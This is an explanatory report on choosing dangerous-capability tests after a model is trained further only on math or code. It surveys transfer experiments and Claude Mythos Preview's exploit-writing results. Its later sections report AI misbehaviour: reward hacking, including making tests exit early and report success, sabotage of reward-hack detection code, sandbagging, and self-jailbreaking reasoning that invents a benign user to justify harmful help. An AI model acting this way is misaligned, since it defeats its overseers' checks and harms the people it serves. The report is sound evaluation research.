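# Which dangerous capabilities to test for when a language model is trained further only on math or code

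## What a math or code training run is, and what has to be decided about testing it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its abilities are stored in billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, which takes weeks or months and gives it general knowledge. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers show the model examples to imitate, reward answers that people prefer, or reward answers that are correct. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to an international scientific survey, attributes many of the biggest recent gains in ability to post-training and counts rewards for correct answers among its most important techniques.

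Developers often improve a finished model by training it further on only math problems or coding tasks. Nothing in such a benign-domain run is dangerous in itself. But the model uses the same weights for everything, so training that improves its algebra may also change its ability to attack a computer network or troubleshoot a failed laboratory experiment. Developers test for such abilities with dangerous-capability evaluations, and after a benign-domain run they have to decide which of these to repeat.

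### How a model learns from checked answers

Training on math or code usually uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, for example by exact match with a known answer or by running software tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on such training, contrasts it with preference tuning, in which a learned model of human preferences scores the outputs.

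Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 5. The answer is 27, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 6 of them are also multiples of 5. The developer has the model make several attempts, perhaps eight, which differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. Each attempt works through some reasoning and ends with an answer in a marked box. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that brought the method wide attention, describes this arrangement. A simple rule finds and checks the boxed answer, and attempts that follow the required format earn a second reward. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a later project, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with nothing for format. Its checker used algebra software so that equivalent answers such as 54/2 would also pass.

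Suppose three of the eight attempts reach 27. In a widely used family of methods, known as GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training program compares each attempt with the average of its group. In the simplest version the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r_i is the reward for that attempt and r̄ is the mean reward of the group. With r̄ = 3/8, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The program then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the word choices in the correct attempts become more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Useful tasks therefore sit near the edge of what the model can already do.

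A programming task needs a different checker. Suppose the model must write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. In the developer's test cases, the lists 3, 9, 5 and 9, 9, 5 should both give 5. An attempt that sorts the list from high to low and takes the second entry passes the first test but fails the second, where it returns 9. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints a minimal checker that runs the model's code against the tests with a time limit of three seconds and returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *AceReason-Nemotron* used the same all-or-nothing rule. Checking 1,024 programs took about nine minutes, even with 64 checks running in parallel. Math answers take a very different amount of time to check, so the paper proposed training on math alone and code alone, in separate stages. Engineers therefore have ordinary reasons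 to confine a run to one harmless subject.

Math and code are attractive subjects for training because a computer can grade millions of attempts. By contrast, a biology experiment takes days in a lab, and a persuasive speech has no answer key. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by writers of the international survey, notes that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning for reasoning, with striking results where answers are easy to verify.

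In its basic form, the checker grades only the outcome, not the reasoning. Training therefore strengthens whatever habits led to a right answer, such as making a plan or trying another approach after an error. These habits are not specific to math, which is the basic reason to suspect that the effects of training on a harmless domain might spread to others.

A training run makes many small updates to a model's weights, and the developer saves copies of the weights along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that testers can test. If the developer saves a copy every 100 updates, a run of 2,000 updates produces twenty checkpoints, each with somewhat different abilities. The developer may release one of them, use it inside the company or train it further.

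### The hazard domains

A hazard domain is an area in which high ability could enable severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve AI developers' policies, found that the most common domains are biological weapons, cyber offence and automated AI research. Some policies add manipulation, or loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It includes AI systems that build better AI systems under loss of control.

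Even one company can have two different lists of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and leaves persuasion to other policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The first list may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

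The tests differ by domain. For cyber offence, testers give the model a deliberately vulnerable computer system and see whether it can break in and retrieve hidden text, an exercise called capture the flag. For biological and chemical weapons, they ask it to find the fault in a laboratory procedure, and they compare its answers with those of specialists. For AI research, they set engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted, such as making an algorithm more efficient. A manipulation test measures how far people's beliefs or choices shift after a conversation with the model, relative to a comparison group. For loss of control, testers may check whether the model can evade a monitor, or whether it lies under pressure about something it answers correctly in a neutral setting.

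### How math or code training might reach each domain

We can suggest how harmless training might increase a model's dangerous capabilities in each of these domains. These suggestions are hypotheses, and their plausibility is not evidence that the effect is large or even exists.

Cyber offence is the dangerous capability most directly linked to code training. A programmer looking for a bug and an attacker looking for a vulnerability both start by reading code for the same kind of mistake. The attacker then has to write a program that works, which is what coding rewards train a model to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that systems which write functional code also help create malware. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of a range of models, breaks an autonomous cyber attack down into reasoning, planning and code generation,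 all of which a coding run exercises. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that internal tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, indicated significant advances in both cybersecurity and agentic coding (programming in which the model uses tools to work through a task by itself). This is suggestive but doesn't show that one advance caused the other, since a larger model, or security exercises among the training tasks, would produce the same pattern.

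AI research is nearly as close, because much of the daily work is programming and applied mathematics. Bengio and colleagues single out mathematical reasoning as important to monitor because it improves performance in other areas, such as complex scientific problems and AI research.

It is more doubtful that math or code training would improve a model's abilities in biology. Working out why an experiment failed resembles debugging, because both involve listing possible causes, identifying what each would predict, and ruling causes out. A model that gets better at debugging software might therefore get better at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. But math problems contain no facts about pathogens. If the skill does transfer, an experiment should show gains on questions where the model already has the facts but lacks the inference, and small or no gains on questions of pure recall.

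Training on long coding tasks could lead to loss of control. It rewards a model for keeping to a plan over many steps, recovering from errors and acting on a computer without help, and a model would need the same abilities to operate outside human direction. A less obvious worry is that if the tests for a programming task are weak, a model can earn the reward by exploiting a gap in them without solving the problem, and training will then reinforce the exploit.

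The case for testing is weakest for manipulation. A math run doesn't reward understanding people. The strongest argument for testing is that longer planning might help a model steer a conversation, but it might equally have no effect.

These routes do not require the run to create any new skill. Verma, whose experiments used one or a few graphics processors, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do but does not expand it. Even if that is true in general, greater reliability alone could carry a model across a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. If each step of a ten-step attack succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

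### What a test result can establish

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. When the danger is a human attacker, the attacker supplies the intent, so testers mainly need to know the model's capability. In loss of control, the harmful act may start with the model, so propensity matters too. OpenAI therefore uses "ability and propensity" to define two of the areas it studies, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (performing differently under test than in real conditions). A math or code run can change propensity without changing capability. A model that could always have written code to fool a test may do so more often after training has rewarded it, and a hacking benchmark would show no change.

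Capability is hard to measure too, because a model does not display its full ability on request. Testers try to draw it out, a process called elicitation, by trying different prompts, allowing more computation, supplying tools and software that let the model work in many steps, and sometimes fine-tuning it for the task. They also use versions with the safety refusals largely removed, since a refusal lowers a score just as ignorance does. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the tools were faulty, or that it underperformed deliberately. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

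This matters especially when testers compare a model before and after a run. Training on math may change how long the model reasons or how it lays out an answer, so a test setup tuned to the old version may suit the new one badly. The difference between the two scores then reflects both the change in ability and the change in fit, which can hide a real gain. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice from an industry body of AI developers, recommends more testing in some cases when a score is unexpectedly low.

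Evaluations also differ in how much effort they take. Screening evaluations are automated, take little effort, and are used to decide whether further testing is needed. In-depth evaluations need experts, and may involve specialists trying to misuse the model, outside assessors, or trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. OpenAI calls the two types "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives", and sets in advance the screening score that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Targeted tests of the skills a novice lacks and would need to cause serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and full simulations of a threat are so demanding that they may not be feasible for every model.

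General screening tests are harder to interpret after a training run aimed at mathematics. The Frontier Model Forum recommends broad tests, including mathematical reasoning, because their scores correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields, so developers can infer something about a hazard domain without testing it exhaustively. But that correlation comes from models that improved at many things together. When a developer has trained a model specifically for math, it is unclear what they can infer about biology or hacking from a higher math score. They could overestimate or underestimate the model's ability in those fields. The Forum warns that a model may look unchanged on general tests and still have improved in a narrow field relevant to risk.

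### Three decisions, and two answers that are too simple

A developer training a model further only on math or code must make three decisions about testing, which are easy to confuse. Coverage is the choice of hazard domains to test. The trigger is the size or kind of change that calls for a re-assessment, a new full round of dangerous-capability evaluation. Depth is how thorough the testing should be at each checkpoint. A company might screen for every hazard at each checkpoint but have no rule for when a higher score should make it reconsider its earlier judgement, or it might have a strict rule but test in only one domain.

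How much to test at each stage depends partly on the hazard. Misuse by attackers with few resources generally requires wide release, so, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, testing for it can wait until release is near. A model that acts autonomously or deceives its testers can cause trouble inside the company while training continues, so testing for these hazards just before release is too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident and early results from Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

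A developer could test only the nearest domain, which means cyber offence after a coding run and perhaps AI research after a math run. This takes few tests and covers the capabilities most likely to improve. But it assumes, without checking, that the training does not carry over to other domains. If it does carry over into biology or into a tendency to evade oversight, a developer who tests only for hacking will not find out, and will see the lack of bad results as reassuring.

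The opposite policy is to test everything at every checkpoint. This costs money, delays training while staff wait for results, and produces false alarms. Suppose that each test has a 5% chance of signalling danger when nothing has changed. With five domains and a single checkpoint, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Twenty checkpoints would mean a hundred tests and about five expected false alarms. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble one another, so the alarms would tend to cluster, but the expected number is the same. If each alarm calls for an in-depth evaluation of a week or two, the specialists will spend much of their time investigating false alarms.

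The Frontier Model Forum accepts some of this waste because it considers missing a harmful capability worse than running an unnecessary test. That seems right for any single decision, but it is less convincing as a rule for a whole run. The same few experts have to investigate both real and false alarms, and a team that has chased several false alarms may be slow to respond to the next alarm. How much testing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often and how much math and code training changes what a model can do in other domains.

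## Experiments on what math and code training changes in other domains

Controlled experiments show that reinforcement learning on math usually makes a model better at programming and often better at science questions. The effects on its performance in medicine, law and finance are weaker and less consistent. We know much less about how math or code training affects the risks of hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, because researchers have rarely tested the same model for those hazards before and after a math-only or code-only run. A developer therefore has to infer changes in dangerous skills from changes in ordinary ones.

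### Programming, science and medicine

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most reason to doubt that training on math and code improves performance in other subjects. It tested 18 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) that had gone through reinforcement learning, most of them on math, code or both. It compared each with the model it started from on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other subjects.

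Models trained only on math improved by 4.8 points at code, and models trained only on code improved by 15.4 points at math. On questions about law, finance, medicine and fact-checking, these models' scores fell by 0.3 points on average.

Results varied so widely across the 18 models that these averages are poor forecasts for any particular one. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 elsewhere. The 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in its own subject and 24 elsewhere.

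The 18 models also differed in their data and training methods, so Hu and colleagues ran an experiment in which they trained three copies of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with identical settings. Each copy saw 40,000 problems from a single area: math, code, or subjects that depend more on knowledge. The math copy gained 3.1 points on math and lost 1.8 on everything else combined, which included a gain on code and a loss on knowledge questions. The code copy also got worse at knowledge questions. During the math run, the gap between math and other subjects widened for about one pass through the data, then levelled off.

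A second starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained 6.5 points on math and 1.4 in other domains. Hu and colleagues read this as confirmation, because the gap between the change in math and the change elsewhere was about five points in both models. For a developer worried about hazards, the relevant quantity is the change outside math rather than the gap, because a model becomes more dangerous when its score in a hazard domain rises, even if its math score rises more. Outside math, the first model lost 1.8 points and the second gained 1.4.

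The medical scores need particular caution. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model for several of the 18, scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research. Random guessing would score about 33%. The grading program probably failed to find an answer in the expected format most of the time, so a change in such a score may not reflect a change in medical knowledge.

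*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains outside math. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained, on about 47,000 math examples. They trained one with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here written by the larger Qwen3-32B. All figures are percentages.

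| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition math | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| HeadQA | health-care exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

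The science and health results fit the earlier prediction for biology, that math practice would help with inference more than recall. Reinforcement learning raised the science score by 15 points and the health score by less than 3. Two benchmarks are weak evidence, however, and neither measures what a weapons developer would need to know.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index. For each benchmark they calculate the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the starting score. The index is then

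TI = 100 × (average relative gain outside math) / (average relative gain in math)

Most of the reported index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning on the four other reasoning benchmarks comes from ACPBench, where the starting score was so low that the relative gain exceeded 500%. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15. Both kinds of training raised the ACPBench score above 65%, so the original model may have scored low only because it failed to answer in a usable form. A finished model, which already follows instructions, would have much less to gain in this way.

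The supervised copy learned nearly as much math but became far worse at following instructions. To find out why, Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training had shifted the model's word probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities. On instruction-following tasks, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one version of the supervised fine-tuning. When both copies were asked to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reinforcement-learning copy's reply had changed rank from the original model. In the supervised copy's reply, 158 tokens had changed rank, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm", which are typical of working through a math problem.

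A plausible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning reweights the model's own attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing. A math run that begins by imitating a stronger model's solutions may therefore have wider side effects, and it could also teach the model skills it lacked. A developer should know which method a run used before deciding how widely to test.

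How much a model improves also depends on the subject being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects. Math, code and science improved even when the training came from a different subject. Logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables improved little unless the model had been trained on them. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because pre-training had already exposed the models to a great deal of math, code and science, so almost any reasoning training helped them use it.

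Their method may make transfer look somewhat stronger than it is, because for each run they kept the checkpoint with the best average over thirteen tasks. Most of those tasks were outside the training subject, so this favours checkpoints that also improved in other subjects.

They also found that two math runs can have different side effects. When trained on the full range of math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.8% on AIME and 82.3% on HumanEval, a test of simple programming. When trained on mostly hard problems, it scored 21.7% on AIME and 73.1% on HumanEval. Accuracy on easier tasks outside math collapsed during the harder run, after roughly 100 steps for one task and 150 for another. Test results from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for the next, even when the training data has not changed.

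### A coding run on a very large model

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, but Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. They trained it only on 1,700 coding tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change a real software project without breaking existing features, and in the other 700 it had to produce some result in a command-line environment. The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the work passed, but for the software projects it fell to zero if the model broke any existing feature covered by the tests.

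The model improved on all six benchmarks tested. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems, rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. On SWE-Marathon, where a task can take many hours, it went from solving 1 of 20 tasks to 5, although its training had included nothing that long.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes closest to measuring hazards, because its 89 command-line tasks include some in security and scientific computing. The score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, which is about thirteen more tasks solved. Mehta and colleagues do not report the gain by subject, so it might include several security tasks or none. The starting score also came from an outside evaluator's runs, while the final score came from a single run by Mehta and colleagues.

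Mehta and colleagues' reading of the model's work is more informative than the totals. On DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing projects, the original model mostly failed by a small margin, and its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. After training, the model kept track of every requirement and wrote tests from the specification, whereas before it had tested only what it had built. The median number of steps also fell from 150 to 98. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work, and that it already had most of the subject knowledge before training.

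If that is right, it matters for hacking, since a nearly complete attack usually achieves nothing. It also matters for deciding when to test again, because a rule based on the amount of training computation could easily miss a run this small. The run made one pass through 1,700 tasks and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The result should be treated with some caution because the three authors work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind and has an interest in showing that they work.

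### The missing measurements on hazard benchmarks

None of these experiments used a benchmark designed to measure dangerous capabilities, though two well-known ones are public. WMDP has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and Cybench has 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions. A team that can train an open model on math could run both benchmarks before and after training. Hardly anyone has published such a comparison, and this is the most important gap in the evidence.

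The closest substitutes for a direct test concern hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models before and after further training, and their scores in hacking contests improved by about 10% on average. But the models learned by imitating worked examples, more than four-fifths of which came from security and hardware tasks and the rest from ordinary coding, so the result cannot show what coding practice alone would have done.

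The training in *unix-ctf* (2026) was closer to a harmless run. The model practised automatically generated tasks in Unix, the family of operating systems behind most servers, and was tested on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 challenges from a student hacking competition. Training changed which kinds of challenge the model solved more than how many, and the gains were mainly on challenges that need Unix skills. One version, which first learned the answer format from examples, solved 43.6% of new Unix tasks but only 23% of the hacking challenges. A version without that preparation solved 27.6% of the Unix tasks and 32% of the hacking challenges. Progress on the training tasks would therefore have been a misleading sign of hacking ability.

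Some companies publish hazard scores, but usually to answer other questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model from Meta with similar models rather than with an earlier version of itself. It solved 25% of Cybench, while the others solved 17% to 27%. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to make gpt-oss-120b more dangerous by giving it a web browser and training it with reinforcement learning on biology data. The model still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. Math training alone would probably not have closed that gap either, though a stronger model might start much closer to the experts.

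Running the missing comparison would not settle the matter at once, because Cybench is small. Suppose a model solves 10 of the 40 challenges before a math run and 14 afterwards, a rise from 25% to 35%. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) ≈ 0.10

The uncertainty is as large as the change. Repeating each challenge many times and comparing results challenge by challenge would reduce it. A convincing study would also need several training runs with different random seeds, and a comparison model trained on other harmless tasks to separate the effect of math training from that of further training in general.

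### Adding ability or making it reliable

Researchers disagree about whether further training on math or code gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. The answer affects which dangerous capabilities a developer should test for, because an ability the model already had could appear in a domain that the training didn't cover.

The usual way to study the question is to give the model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

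pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the original model solves each in 5% of attempts. It scores 5% with one attempt per problem and 96% with 64. After training, it solves one problem in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. Its score with one attempt rises to 30%, but its score with 64 attempts falls to 50% because it can now solve only one of the two problems.

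Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning improved models when they had few attempts, but that the original models caught up when given enough attempts. They concluded that such training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Verma similarly concluded that the method sharpens existing skills.

Other odd results support this view. Cheng and colleagues review experiments in which models improved at math after training on a single example, or with random or even wrong rewards. Such training cannot teach much math, so it must have drawn out something already there. These effects are strong in Qwen models and much weaker in some other families. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that, in models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the replies, improved math and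 code almost as much as training on math with checked answers.

Cheng and colleagues tested Yue and colleagues' claim on their own models, which they had trained on all six subjects. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the original 32-billion-parameter model did not catch up within the range tested. On Zebra puzzles, which require working out from clues which person has which attributes, training widened the range of puzzles that models of both sizes could solve. Cheng and colleagues also warn that pass@k depends on the sampling settings. The trained models did better at large *k* when word choice was more random.

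The puzzle result is the best evidence here that such training can add an ability. But the models were trained on Zebra puzzles, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do in a subject it is trained on, not that a math run could add a new ability in biology. Cheng and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that prolonged training led to strategies the original model did not produce even in a very large number of attempts. A long run might therefore add abilities that a short experiment would miss.

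If further training mainly draws out abilities a model already has, the subject of that training is a weak guide to what will improve, and the pre-training data matters more. A model that was pre-trained on many accounts of software vulnerabilities could become better at hacking after training on algebra. If developers removed virology papers from the pre-training data, the model would have less knowledge of virology to draw out. This is a reason to screen many domains after training. Developers could also estimate how much the training might improve the model by giving the version from before the training many attempts at each hazard test.

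If training adds new ability, most of it should appear in or near the subject the model practised. After a coding run, a developer could then concentrate on testing cyber offence and AI research. Those tests would have to be thorough, because many attempts by the earlier model would no longer indicate the limit of what the trained model can do.

The evidence favours the view that training on math or code mostly brings out abilities the model already has in distant subjects, but sometimes adds to its abilities in the subject it trains on. That suggests screening many subjects with quick tests and testing more deeply in those close to the training subject.

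Greater reliability helps some attackers more than others. A hacker who makes 64 attempts on a private copy of some software will know which attempt worked. Training that raises the success rate from one in 64 to one in two saves that hacker money but adds few targets the hacker could not already break into. A novice in a laboratory cannot easily tell which of 64 conflicting protocols is right, so the novice mostly needs reliability. Improving reliability alone could therefore matter more in biology than in hacking, although training on code seems more likely to improve it in hacking. A hacker attacking a live network also needs reliability, because failures can alert the defenders.

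### Training on security tasks as a check

If math, code and hacking draw on a common skill, training on security should also improve math or general coding. One result looks like strong support for this. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security model with 8 billion parameters whose score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 33.1% to 43.3% during reinforcement learning.

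But the data for that stage contained math problems, along with security tasks and instruction-following exercises, so the model got better at math after practising it. An earlier security model from the same developers, which does not write out its reasoning, already scored 43.6%.

The benchmarks that the training did not target are more useful. The score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell from 82.3% to 79.9%. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from several documents, the score rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score to trouble following instructions, not to missing knowledge. Within security, the model improved by 9.7 points at identifying attack techniques in reports but lost 2.4 points on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge. As in the math experiments, the training seems to have improved the model's use of information more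 than it added to its knowledge.

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B for about 250 steps on easy puzzles in which the model must recover a hidden text by exploiting a weak cipher. The model could write and run Python programs. Its pass@8 on new puzzles rose by about 0.8, to roughly 0.9.

They then tested the model on picoCTF, a set of 120 hacking challenges that also covers websites, digital forensics and reverse engineering. Pass@8 rose by 0.11 when the training puzzles had included hints, but by only 0.01 when they had not. Scores were low partly because 95 of the challenges came with files that the model's tools could not handle efficiently.

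Much of the model's early progress was in using a tool and reporting an answer, which an ordinary coding run would also teach. In the training records, the share of its programs that ran without error rose from 39% to about 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share of answers in the correct format doubled to nearly 80% in the first 50 steps. The share of puzzles solved rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. Muzsai and colleagues did not test math or general programming, so we do not know whether hacking practice improves either.

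### Changes in behaviour

A harmless training run can also change what a model tends to do, for example through reward hacking, in which the model exploits weak checks. Yang and colleagues saw a mild case in an early run. Their checker graded only final answers, and the model began to write only "No" in place of its reasoning, whatever the question. They stopped this by penalizing missing, very short or repetitive reasoning.

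Anthropic reported a much more serious case in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the test program exit early and report success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to work on code for research into detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

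Ordinary safety training, based on chat-like conversations, made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it used tools. Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in the safety training, and, most surprisingly, telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. With the third remedy, the model kept cheating but the misbehaviour mostly didn't spread, perhaps because the training no longer linked cheating with being harmful in general.

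The experiment shows that a training run containing only programming tasks can make a model more likely to undermine its developers. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation could miss this completely. The experiment does not estimate how often normal coding runs have this effect, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and chose environments where they would work. Still, if a developer finds that a model has been exploiting the tests used as rewards, that alone is a reason to test it for sabotage and deception.

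The other change is that models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined open-weight models trained to reason on harmless subjects such as math or code. Several recognised in their written reasoning that a request was harmful, then found a justification for helping. For example, when asked for a plan to steal credit card details from a shop, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested it. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data was enough to keep the models refusing such requests.

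In tests of the security model from Yang and colleagues, refusals depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the model handled 54% safely without a system prompt and 93% with a suitable one. A separate filtering model raised the figure to 98%. Yang and colleagues do not report the rate before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the training weakened refusals. Because the system prompt made such a large difference, a developer should measure refusals with and without it, particularly if the weights will be public and users can write their own system prompts.

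A loss of refusals can also look like a gain in capability. If a model answers more virology questions after math training, it may have become better at virology, or it may have stopped refusing. Comparing the model before and after training, with refusals removed from both versions, would show which. If only the ordinary versions differ, the safeguards need repair, but there is no reason to think the model has learned any virology.

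### Why small models may mislead

Most of the controlled experiments use models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, because few researchers can afford to train larger ones repeatedly. Frontier models may respond differently, and it is unclear in which direction. Cheng and colleagues found that, on the same problems, training extended what their larger model could solve but not what their smaller one could, so experiments on small models may underestimate what training can add. Hu and colleagues found that as models grew, gains in the training subject increased by more than gains elsewhere, so small models may also give too high an estimate of how evenly the benefits spread.

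Experiments on small models can also miss an effect because the models are too weak to show it. If a model can't carry out any step of an attack, its score will stay near zero even if its planning improves. A larger model may be able to carry out every step and fail only because it skips one or does not check its work. Mehta and colleagues found failures of that kind in the trillion-parameter model, and a short training run on coding tasks corrected many of them. A frontier model may already solve nearly every problem in an older benchmark, which leaves little room for a gain to appear.

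The results also depend on which model the training starts from. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues started with models fresh from pre-training, which often fail because they do not answer in a usable format. Much of the models' improvement may come from learning to answer properly, which a finished model can already do. If so, small experiments like these overstate transfer. Experiments on models fresh from pre-training also cannot show whether further training weakens refusals and other safety training, because those models have not had any.

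A large gain in a small model is still a good reason to test the same domain in a large one. If the small model shows no gain, that is much weaker evidence that the domain is safe to skip. Releases such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview involve large enough models, but developers change many things between releases, so it is hard to tell which part of the training caused a new ability.

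## Claude Mythos Preview and the origin of its hacking skill

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, largely because of its skill at hacking. The company gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, states "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and attributes them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

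If that is right, Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of ordinary training producing a dangerous skill in a frontier model. Its implications for training on math or code alone are less clear, because Anthropic changed much more than the math and code training between models and has not published what the training contained.

### How much better the model became at hacking

To attack software through a flaw, a hacker must find the flaw, called a vulnerability, and then write an exploit, a program that uses it to do something forbidden. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, was already good at finding flaws. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), it found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code before its release in February. But it almost never managed to write an exploit without help.

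Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, describes a benchmark of 250 trials, which would make Mythos Preview's success rate about 72%.

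Nearly all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. Overall it could use four distinct bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a working attack on a real user's browser.

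Removing the two bugs raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised these bugs as the best ones and spent its effort on them without being able to exploit them. If so, a model can score lower on such a test because its judgement has improved faster than its skill.

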